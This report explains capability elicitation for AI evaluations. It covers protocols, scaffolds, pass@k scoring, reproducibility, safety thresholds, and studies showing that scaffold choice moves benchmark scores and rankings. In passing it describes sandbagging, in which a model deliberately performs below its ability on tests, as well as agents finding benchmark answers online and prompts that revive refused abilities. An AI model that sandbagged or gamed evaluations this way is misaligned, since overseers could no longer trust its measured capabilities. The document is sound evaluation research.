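# Defining capability elicitation so that different evaluators get the same result

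## What elicitation means and what counts as the same result

Capability elicitation is the effort to make a trained AI model show an ability at the level an evaluation is meant to measure. Both developers and outside evaluators, such as government institutes, non-profit organisations and paid auditors, do this work. They write instructions for the model, give it tools, allow it more computing time and sometimes train it a little further. Companies and regulators use the scores to judge whether a model is dangerous, for instance whether it could help someone break into a computer network. The scores depend heavily on how much elicitation the evaluator did.

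Suppose two teams test the same model on the same 100 tasks, each of which is to repair a faulty computer program. One team gives the model the task and allows a single short answer. The model repairs 45 programs. The other team lets the model run the program, read the error messages and revise its repair, and allows it many times as much text. The model repairs 62. Neither team made a mistake, but their measurements of how well the model repairs programs differ by 17 percentage points.

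### The choices behind a score

The model here is a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, set by training. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. The prompt is the text the evaluator gives the model, including the task, the instructions and perhaps some worked examples. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop. The team that got 62% used one. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model works through a task before it answers, and the token budget is the maximum number of tokens it may read and write on one attempt.

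Evaluators also choose how many attempts to allow. Under the pass@k scoring rule, a task counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and attempts are independent, its pass@1 score is about 30% and its pass@5 score is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). A model that always solves 30 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 70 scores 30% on both pass@1 and pass@5.

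Fine-tuning goes further than any of these choices because it changes the model's parameters, by training it on a comparatively small set of extra examples. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also lists techniques such as picking the best of several candidate answers and having several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

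All the choices an evaluator makes, down to the scoring rule, form the protocol. Strictly the tasks belong to it as well, but the two teams shared their tasks, so it helps to write them separately. With m for the model, p for the rest of the protocol and T for the tasks, the score is a function of three things:

S(m, p, T)

The teams found that S(m, p₁, T) = 0.45 and S(m, p₂, T) = 0.62. People usually use "the model's capability" to mean a fact about m, or perhaps about m and a kind of task. But the score also depends on p, so the function doesn't define such a fact until someone specifies how to handle p. The elicitation gap is how much higher an evaluator's score would have been with more or better elicitation. It equals S(m, p*, T) − S(m, p, T), where p is the protocol the evaluator used and p* is the better one. The gap is at least seventeen points for the team with the short answers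 and unknown for the other team.

Running the test more often does not help. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, trace the habit of averaging scores to classical test theory, a model from the testing of people, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. The error has a mean of zero, so it washes out over many questions. For AI systems they write the score on question i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

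where θᵢ is the underlying ability on that question and εᵢ is random error. The terms between them are systematic shifts that come from the phrasing of the question (xᵢ), settings such as the randomness of the model's word choice (h), and context such as standing instructions (c). Repetition shrinks only the last term. Fifty more runs by the team with the short answers would give a more precise 45%.

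To recover θᵢ, an evaluator must assume that the shifts cancel out across all natural phrasings of the question. Benchmark makers usually write one phrasing per question, often in one house style, so their data cannot support that assumption. Even with the protocol settled, an evaluator needs a theory to infer ability from a score. Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on tasks from two benchmarks and found a case where one model had the same accuracy on two sets of questions, but a method that accounts for question difficulty estimated its ability as lower on the easier set.

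*Position* argues for stating such theories openly, without choosing one. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adopts a theory in which a capability is a hidden property of a system that explains and predicts success across tasks, and more of it always means better performance. A propensity, by contrast, is a tendency to behave in some way, such as flattering the user, and too much or too little of it can do harm. On this definition, 45% and 62% are both evidence about the capability, but neither is the capability itself.

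The definition also has to separate m from p. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) identify a model by its architecture, parameters and version. They assign tools, settings, token limits and the means of access to the "operational context". Fine-tuning therefore produces a new model, since it changes the parameters. This division is clear but a little awkward in practice, because evaluators fine-tune a model to learn about the original. If the fine-tuning is tiny compared with the original training, they can reasonably infer that an ability that appears afterwards was probably already there. This inference becomes weaker as the amount of fine-tuning grows.

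### What elicitation aims at

Which protocols should count? Evaluators have given at least three answers.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, defines elicitation for risk assessment as a procedure that puts an upper bound on how well a model might perform a task in a particular deployment. The evaluator picks a measure of harm, such as the number of hidden flaws a model inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluator then chooses a substitute task that is safe to run, performs elicitation on it, and estimates the worst that could happen in real use. Redwood distinguishes two things that the bound might have to cover. One is what a human adversary could get out of the model by building scaffolds for it or fine-tuning it. The other is what the model itself might do when some input in deployment unlocks behaviour that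 the test never triggered. The bound applies only to one deployment under fixed conditions, so the evaluator has to test again if better scaffolds appear.

In March 2024 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published guidelines for measuring the capabilities "likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", even if nobody has made those enhancements yet. METR gives three reasons. Somebody may modify the model later if its developer publishes the parameters, a thief takes them or an employee misuses them. If a model is widely available, its users will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to predict what the cleverest of them will achieve. And a developer might have adjusted a model to fail the specific tests while keeping most of the ability, which active elicitation makes harder. METR described its guidelines as informed guesses and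 had not yet used them for a full evaluation.

*Best Practice* (2026) gives a broader definition. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Under this definition, elicitation serves to measure capabilities "at a level relevant to the evaluation objective", which the glossary notes is not always the upper bound. For example, an evaluator may want to know how a model typically performs for ordinary customers. Elicitation still matters in that case, because a prompt that suits the model badly would misrepresent ordinary use too.

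These definitions lead to different judgments of the two teams' scores. If the developer sells the model only as a chat service with short replies and no tools, 45% is a fair answer to the International Network's question about ordinary use. Redwood's bound for the same service must allow for users who write better prompts or ask several times, so it is above 45%, but it could be below 62% if no user can connect tools. METR would count the tools regardless, since someone could add them later, and would also ask whether a third team could easily beat 62%.

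The International Network's wording is the most general of the three, and the other two are special cases in which the objective is to find the worst that could happen. Because it is so general, it places no constraint on p until the evaluator has stated the objective quite exactly. "Can this model repair programs?" is too vague, but "Can a customer with no programming experience get a working repair from the chat service in one reply?" is nearly exact enough.

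Rules for developers tend to combine the aims. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. A single score can hardly match both, because a well-funded criminal group and an ordinary customer would not use the same protocol. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that ties elicitation to the resources of the people it worries about. The assessment gives this part of the policy 75% and recommends specifying those resources and how much computing power the developer would spend on fine-tuning. Without such figures, another evaluator could follow the policy and still choose a different p.

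### Capability as what a model does when it tries

Cognitive scientists have long separated competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to models: a single test result does not prove that a model has or lacks a capacity. For example, a model may assign the highest probability to the right answer but be unable to give it in the format the test requires.

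A simple definition is that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of conditions. This allows for failures caused by bad prompts, but it is too broad. If an evaluator tells a model to reply "57" to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model answers correctly without doing any addition. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a model has memorised the answers to a benchmark.

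In an older philosophical analysis of human ability, a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. The conditional analysis of model abilities applies this idea to machine learning. A model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. Here, a model "tries" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output aims at the task, which implies nothing about intentions or an inner life.

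An evaluator can test whether a model is adding by changing the input. The model's answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when the plus sign is replaced with the words "the sum of". A model that always replies "57" fails as soon as the numbers change. The evaluator discards outputs that fail the test and calculates the success rate on the rest. Suppose the transcripts (full records of what the model read, wrote and did) show that the model refused ten of the 100 tasks in the run that scored 45%. Without those refusals, it succeeded on 45 of 90 attempts, or 50%.

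The analysis explains why a cleverly worded prompt can bring back an ability that a model has been trained to refuse to use. Training a model to decline harmful requests mostly makes it attempt them less often, without changing how often it succeeds when it does attempt them. The same explanation covers sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability in a test, either because somebody trained it to or as its own strategy, since the output does not aim at success. The analysis also gives a reason not to use an identical prompt for every model. Conditions that suit one model may hinder another, so a fair comparison may need different prompts.

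This definition has its own difficulties. If training made a model refuse so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt a task, the conditional might still be true, though most people would say the model had lost the ability. For some tasks, such as translation, nearly any change to the input changes the correct answer, so the test has nothing harmless to vary. The hardest problem for an evaluator is the phrase "some set of conditions". One good protocol is enough to show that a capability exists, but no number of failed ones can rule it out, because the next might have worked.

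### Three kinds of agreement

Repeatability is agreement between repeated runs by the same team under the same protocol. It is never perfect. The International Network notes that outputs vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's word choice, because of how providers group requests. In the example, if the model's attempts are independent, the standard deviation of a score near 45% on 100 fixed tasks is at most √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100), or about five points. A team that got 45% on Monday could easily get 41% on Tuesday. The standard deviation of the difference between two such scores is at most about seven points, so chance alone would rarely produce a seventeen-point gap.

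Results are reproducible if they agree when different teams work from the same specification, which is a written description of a protocol, meant to let another team repeat the evaluation. The two teams never shared a specification, so they disagree about which protocol to use, and this is not a failure of reproducibility. Reproducibility would have failed if the team with the scaffold had written down its method and a third team had followed the text but got 53%. Such failures may be common, since *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

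Teams can also agree on the conclusion while their scores differ. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 80% or more, both teams report "below the threshold", and the seventeen-point gap does not affect the decision. With a threshold of 60%, it would. Equal scores can also lead to opposite conclusions if only one team adds a safety margin for later improvements. Agreement on the conclusion probably matters most to a regulator, but it is also the easiest kind to get for a bad reason, since two teams that both stopped early will both report "below".

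### Why thresholds make under-elicitation costly

Many developers have published safety frameworks that require stronger security, limits on use or no release for a model that crosses a capability threshold. If the threshold is 60% and only the short-answer team tests the example model, the developer releases it without those protections. Any customer who can build a scaffold can then get it to perform above the threshold. If the developer has published the parameters, it cannot take them back. If testing instead overstates the model's capability, the developer loses money and time but can correct the error by testing again.

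This asymmetry explains why the AI Security Institute treats avoiding underestimates as a key priority. But it does not justify every method that raises a score. An evaluator who adjusts prompts and tools while watching the results on the same 100 tasks may end up with a protocol that works only on those tasks. Evaluators usually guard against this by tuning on a development set and reporting only the score on a test set of separate tasks that they did not use for tuning.

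Elicitation matters more when the law relies on evaluations. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart list adequate elicitation among the assumptions behind any claim that a model is safe because it scored low, and they judge that developers could not yet justify many of these assumptions. They argue that regulation should halt development where the justification is inadequate, just as it should where tests show unacceptable danger. Such a rule would need an agreed definition of adequate elicitation.

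There are four main views on how to specify elicitation. The fixed-procedure view holds that evaluators should publish one protocol, p₀, and report every model's score under it, S(m, p₀, T). The maximal view holds that they should report the highest score each model reaches under any protocol they can devise. The capability-curve view holds that they should plot each model's score against its computing budget and let readers find the budget that concerns them. The sampling view holds that they should draw many protocols from a stated range and report the average and spread of the scores.

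## How much scores change with the prompt and the scaffold

All four views have to deal with score differences between protocols, and the size of those differences depends on what the evaluator changes. In the few tests on recent models, rewording the prompt moved scores by a few points at most. Changing the scaffold has moved scores by anywhere from zero to more than 40 points.

### Wording and format

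Researchers first studied the problem in prompts. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues found that changing the format of few-shot prompts (those with a handful of worked examples) without changing their meaning could sharply shift the scores of open models. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) cites their argument that a score from a single format can misrepresent a model. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reviews other early studies that found similar effects from punctuation, capital letters and the order of the examples. Adding the phrase "let's think step by step" noticeably improved performance on reasoning tasks.

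Such changes still affect newer models. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors alone lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, by about 2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. That small loss is enough to reorder models that are close together on a leaderboard. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that rewording an instruction had almost no effect on three open reasoning models, but it measured only whether the models followed instructions about how to reason.

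An evaluator who also changes the tools, the scaffold and the computing budget can move a score much further. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) distinguishes low elicitation, where nobody has optimised the scaffold or given the model extra computing time, from high elicitation. For high elicitation, it uses the highest publicly reported scores. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, reports the paper's two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, as 33% and 62.2%. This 29-point gap has several causes, including the choice of the best published result as the higher figure.

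### The SWE-bench leaderboard

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problem reports from open-source projects. For each report, an agent (a model together with its scaffold) writes a fix, and the benchmark runs the project's tests on it. Developers submit their agents to a public leaderboard, so the leaderboard has results for many models in many scaffolds.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, downloaded the results of all 134 submissions in July 2026 and identified the model and scaffold each had used. Only 61 submissions named a single usable model. Among models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median difference between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 points. Among scaffolds that appeared with at least two models, the median difference was 12.0 points. Repeat submissions of the same scaffold with the same model differed by a median of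 5.4 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied most, solving between 168 and 317 tasks across nine scaffolds, a range of 29.8 points. The top thirty entries on the leaderboard are within 8.8 points of one another.

These medians are not quite comparable, because the gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow with the number of entries. Nearly all the repeat submissions came in pairs, while some models had six or more scaffolds. The repeats also weren't identical reruns. One company's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks on three dates, probably more because the scaffold changed than by chance.

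Liu and colleagues also fitted an equation in which the effects of scaffold and model simply add up:

score = μ + α(scaffold) + β(model)

Here μ is a baseline, and each scaffold and each model adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Fitted to 20 pairings of ten scaffolds and seven models, the equation explained 98.9% of the variation in scores. Scaffold effects spanned 37.6 points and model effects spanned 47.9. But the equation has 16 free numbers to match 20 scores, so a close fit was almost guaranteed and is little evidence that scores divide cleanly into separate effects of scaffold and model.

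Self-selection is a bigger problem, because developers decided which model to use, how long to tune the scaffold around it and whether to submit the result. If skilled teams also tend to pick the strongest model available, the equation cannot separate the contributions of the scaffold, the model and the extra work to their success. Liu and colleagues therefore call the effects associations rather than causes.

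If the effects of the model and the scaffold add up, the gap between two scaffolds should be the same for every model. In six of the nine cases where two scaffolds had both run the same two models, the gap differed between the models by more than chance would explain. For one pair of scaffolds, the one that scored higher with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower with GPT-4o, and the gap shifted by 15.1 points. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for the scaffold by subtracting a fixed number from each score.

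### Experiments that swap the scaffold

Starace avoided self-selection by running every combination of model and scaffold in one experiment on GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark whose questions require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models answered 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each, in three scaffolds. The simplest, ReAct, is a loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. The second has a planner, an actor that uses the tools and a rater that judges the answer. In the third, the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

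Starace preregistered four predictions. The first, that the scaffold would change at least one model's Level 1 score by ten points or more, held. The second, that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, failed in the analysis that combined both levels. The third was that the scaffold with a rater would beat the simple loop only at Level 2. At that level, it clearly did so for Anthropic's models, but not for Google's or OpenAI's. The fourth, that planning first would help with questions about files, failed.

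The table gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 2. It leaves out attempts that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

| Model | Simple loop | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

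The largest difference is 28 points, between 56% and 84% for Opus. It shrinks to 14 points if the broken attempts count as wrong answers. The simple loop also had a full web browser instead of the search tool the other two scaffolds had, and it had no text editor, so only the last two columns compare scaffolds with the same tools. Between those columns, Opus's score differs by less than two points, while the score of Haiku, the weakest model, differs by 26. The experiment shows that the choice of scaffold and tools together can lower a strong model's score by many points, but it gives little evidence that the structure of the loop lowered Opus's score.

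A still larger difference comes from CORE-Bench, where an agent must rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and report a result from it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a corrected version with 39 tasks. At the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 37 tasks (94.9%) in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, and 20 (51.3%) in CORE-Agent, a general scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6, however, did best in CORE-Agent, where it solved all 39 tasks, compared with 36 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 32 in the open-source OpenCode. Opus's reasoning settings were not the same in all three scaffolds, so it is harder to attribute its score differences to the scaffold alone.

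Some studies are too small to separate a scaffold's effect from chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 tasks from τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers. The largest difference between scaffolds for any one model was about 27 percentage points, or four of the 15 tasks. If a model has an even chance of passing each task, the difference between two runs of the same setup has a standard deviation of about 18 points. It would therefore be unsurprising for some pair of scaffolds to differ by 27 points even if scaffolds had no effect. Zhang and colleagues describe the noise as of the same order as the effect.

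By contrast, METR found no significant difference between its own scaffolds and commercial coding agents when it measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is roughly how long a task takes a human expert when the model succeeds at it half the time. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in METR's more elaborate scaffold in 14.5% of resamples, which leans towards METR's scaffold.

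METR may have found a smaller difference than the 28 points on GAIA and 44 on CORE-Bench because it checked that the scaffolds worked for the models it tested. It ran each model in whichever of its own two scaffolds seemed to suit that model better. It also read transcripts of tasks where the commercial agents did much worse, and corrected the technical faults it found. In the GAIA experiment, the weak scaffold for Opus was an unmodified default. Two scaffolds that have both been made to work for a given model may well produce similar scores, while an evaluator who uses a scaffold without modifying it can get a score far below both.

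*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) has the best evidence on how similar production scaffolds are, because it includes repeated runs with nothing changed. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome on a median of 13% of tasks. Repeating the run also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. On the easier tasks, which four of the models attempted, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds. Costs varied more, by up to a factor of four for one model.

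But there were exceptions. With the small open model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two scaffolds on the easier tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. Relying on single runs would also have misled the researchers. On the easier tasks, the DeepSeek model's scores in the three scaffolds differed by at most 0.2 points in the first run, but in a second run two of them differed by a statistically significant 3.4 points.

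### How a scaffold changes a score

*MedicalHarness* (2026) divides a scaffold's loop into three procedures: one builds the model's input, one carries out its response, and one determines when to stop. A flaw in any of them can make a capable model fail.

Tool definitions determine which actions a model can take and how it must express them. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four general scaffolds on three sets of computer tasks. In one scaffold, OpenHands, the model Kimi K3 often called the editing tool without supplying the text to insert. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating a failing action, and it ended 48 of Kimi's runs this way. Kimi did not make this mistake in openJiuwen, a scaffold with separate tools for writing and editing files. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that ready-made tools help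 models that are poor at using a command line, while models that are good at it do better with the command line alone.

Long tasks can also exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. Claude Code and OpenCode shorten the history when it grows too long, but mini-SWE-agent does not. In one run of the 45 hard tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, Liu and Han found that mini-SWE-agent hit the limit on 11 tasks, while the other two lost at most one that way. The effect on the score was small, since the other scaffolds also failed most of those 11.

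Stopping rules can lower scores more. In one task from Li and colleagues, Kimi had to move text in a picture, and it started an image editor with a command that never finished. The scaffold PI sets no default time limit on commands, so the run sat idle until the 40-minute deadline and scored zero. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but that scaffold stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned an error. Kimi then identified the problem and completed the task.

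Limits on reply length have a similar effect. When Qwen3.8-27B reached the limit in Claude Code, the scaffold prompted it to continue. OpenCode did not, and 34 of its runs on the easier SWE-bench tasks ended at the limit, all but one of which failed. This probably explains much of OpenCode's lower score with that model. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, but the increase was not statistically significant.

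Scoring software can mark correct answers wrong. METR rescored some runs after finding that its scoring code had rejected some of the commercial agents' correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks.

Developers also train models on records of work in a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned this way lost up to 29 points in a different scaffold, while models without this fine-tuning varied far less. A company's own scaffold is still not always the best one for its models. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 5 on two of their three sets of tasks, but Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra.

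A scaffold can also hide differences between models by handling steps they would otherwise have to do themselves. Zhang and colleagues studied a data-collection benchmark whose scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result automatically. On one task, seven models' submissions contained identical data and received the same score. When the models had to do all of these steps themselves, their accuracy ranged from zero to perfect.

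### Whether better models depend less on the scaffold

Some evidence suggests that stronger models can cope with any reasonable scaffold, in which case the problem would fade with time. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 workplace tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Nine of the models varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points, and Qwen3.8-27B by 39.2. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Claude Opus 5's result changed by no more than one task when they removed Claude Code's editing tools or command line, or used a Claude Code release from a year earlier.

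However, Claude Opus 5's score varied more on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line tasks. Li and colleagues found that it completed 36 of 63 tasks (57%) in OpenHands and 19 (30%) in PI. They ran each combination only once, but a difference of 17 tasks is about three standard deviations, so chance is unlikely to explain it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest of their models on these tasks, varied only between 3% and 10%.

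Task difficulty may account for much of this disagreement. A model's score has little room to vary if the model fails or solves nearly every task. On the easier GAIA questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and three for Opus. On the harder questions, it was 26, 22 and 28. Opus's score therefore depended much more on the scaffold when the questions were hard for it. Difficulty can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because Opus 5.5's score hardly moved on the 45 hard SWE-bench tasks even though it still failed seven to nine of them.

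How much scores change with the scaffold also depends on the scoring rule. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar scores across scaffolds when partly finished work earned partial credit, but the share of tasks it completed in full varied by nine points. An evaluation that counts only complete successes, as many tests of dangerous capabilities do, can therefore remain sensitive to the scaffold even for a strong model.

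### Changes in score and changes in ranking

Changing the scaffold can shift models' scores without changing their ranking, and several studies found fairly stable rankings. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code kept the same order in three scaffold settings on AI research tasks, and no model's best score in three attempts changed by more than 0.035. Starace cites Ndzomga's comparison of 33 scaffolds, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the ranking stable. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven scaffolds, but lower ranks varied more. Kimi K3, for example, was ninth of ten in Claude Code and tied for third in OpenCode.

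In the GAIA experiment, the order of the leading models at Level 2 changed with the scaffold. GPT-5.5 came first in the simple loop, Opus in the scaffold with a rater, and Gemini in the scaffold that plans first. Opus came first only if the broken attempts are left out, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini came first either way.

Li and colleagues found the sharpest reversal on Terminal-Bench 4. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

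| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 | −30.2 |

Claude leads in OpenHands by five tasks in a single run, which could be luck, so the table doesn't establish that Claude is the better model there. Claude's deficit in PI is too large to be luck. The gap between the two models therefore depends heavily on the scaffold.

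A customer choosing between models needs the ranking, and may not care if every score is ten points too low. A safety threshold applies to one model's score, so a stable ranking doesn't help determine whether the model has crossed it. If a developer had set a 50% threshold on these tasks, Claude Opus 5 would have crossed it in OpenHands but not in the other three scaffolds or in Claude Code, where it scored 49.2%.

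## The case for one fixed procedure for every model

If changing the scaffold can turn Claude Opus 5's eight-point lead over GPT-6 Astra into a 30-point deficit, an obvious remedy is to stop changing it. The fixed-procedure view holds every choice constant by running all models under one protocol, p₀. For two models a and b, evaluators then report

S(a, p₀, T) − S(b, p₀, T)

If every model is tested with the same procedure, any difference between two models' scores that is too large for chance must come from the models. Other teams can also rerun the test from a single protocol, without a record of what the evaluator decided about each model.

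Several benchmarks use one fixed procedure to compare models. SWE-bench runs language models in mini-SWE-agent to allow an "apples-to-apples comparison". Terminal-Bench has its own scaffold, Terminus, designed as a "neutral test-bed". The only tool Terminus gives the model is a terminal window to type into, so as not to favour one company's models.

A fixed protocol also limits the evaluator's discretion. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks "hill-climbing", or making changes until the score goes up. The model that received the most attention may then score highest.

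Without an agreed protocol, evaluators run even simple tests differently. Epoch AI compared four public programs that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each program used a different prompt, and the default randomness settings ranged from 0 to 1.0. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness for one open model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain with so few questions. Fixing the prompt for such a test takes little work and may not matter much. For agents, evaluators also have to fix the scaffold, which is harder.

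### Locked scaffolds and disclosed scaffolds

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless readers know the scaffold. The paper accepts two kinds of comparison, both of which require full disclosure. An evaluator can run every model in one locked scaffold, or vary the scaffold deliberately and report how much of the difference in scores it accounts for.

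One example of a locked scaffold is SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench with 731 public tasks. On Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, six leading models run in one standard scaffold scored within 4.9 points of one another. Scores ranged from 41.04% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 45.89% for Claude Opus 4.5, each with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. If the six models were equally good and their errors independent, chance alone would produce a range of about 4.7 points on average. The models attempted the same tasks, so the range expected from chance is probably somewhat lower, but the scores still give little reason to rank the six.

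The SWE-bench Pro leaderboard has since stopped using one procedure. Its five highest entries used the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, and some of the others had a limit of 50 turns while the rest had 250. Claude Opus 4.6 scores six points above Opus 4.5, but the two ran in different scaffolds, so a reader cannot attribute the improvement to the model. Scale Labs discloses both changes in notes under the table.

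Disclosure can also stand on its own, with developers free to choose any scaffold they describe in full. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a standard card for the description, with seven headings:

- execution, such as time limits and network access
- tools and their error messages
- context, including how the scaffold shortens a long history
- scheduling, which covers retries and stopping rules
- observability, or what the scaffold logs
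- verification of the model's output
- governance, meaning permissions and human approval

The card for their own most elaborate scaffold specifies, for example, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step and a 32,000-token cap on context.

Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard is close to this form. Every row names a scaffold. Developers may use their own, although an early version of *Submitting to the Leaderboard* required them to keep the default time limits. In version 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex CLI, and Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code. In Terminus 2, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.2%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so neither lead is secure, but a reader can see that the order depends on the scaffold.

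When two results differ in both model and scaffold, disclosure alone does not show what caused a gap in their scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend testing at least two models in each of at least two scaffolds. They ran three models on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks in three scaffolds, with two runs of each combination. When they compared the ranking of each pair of models between scaffolds, it reversed in six of nine comparisons. This is weak evidence that rankings depend on the scaffold, since some leads were only half a point and three equally good models would produce four or five reversals by chance. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models, but the researchers had chosen models with similar scores and scaffolds that ranged from minimal to elaborate, and they do not claim that the ratio holds generally.

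Free choice also lets a developer try twenty scaffolds and publish an accurate card for the one that makes its model look best, a problem that Zhang, Xu and colleagues leave open. A locked scaffold prevents this, at least if the developer has no say in which scaffold the evaluator chooses.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A team based at Princeton University maintains the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), the most extensive attempt to put this view into practice. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. Before HAL, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same scaffold.

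HAL separates the benchmark from the scaffold. The benchmark supplies the tasks, the files and the scoring code. The scaffold must provide only one function, which takes a task and returns an answer. Shared software starts an isolated machine for each task, enforces time limits, records every call to the model and adds up the cost. It can run hundreds of machines in parallel, which shortens an evaluation from weeks to hours.

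Most of the scaffolds came from earlier research and suit a single benchmark. CORE-Agent, for instance, has prompts written for reproducing scientific papers. The team also built a generalist scaffold, which uses the same tools and prompts for every benchmark, and tested it on three. The specialised scaffold scored higher in nine of twelve comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in eleven of twelve on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Using one protocol for every benchmark as well as every model therefore usually lowers scores.

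Kapoor and colleagues also inspected transcripts with Docent, a tool that uses language models to search for specified behaviour, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases, agents had found a benchmark's answers online. On three benchmarks, agents ran into obstacles such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

Inspection also exposed a faulty scaffold in the official code for τ-bench. Its prompt contains worked examples, some of which were actual tasks from the benchmark, so it leaked test data to the models. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and it excluded the scaffold from its analysis. The results were invalid even though the procedure met both requirements of the fixed-procedure view, since every model had received the same prompt and anyone could have rerun the test and obtained similar scores.

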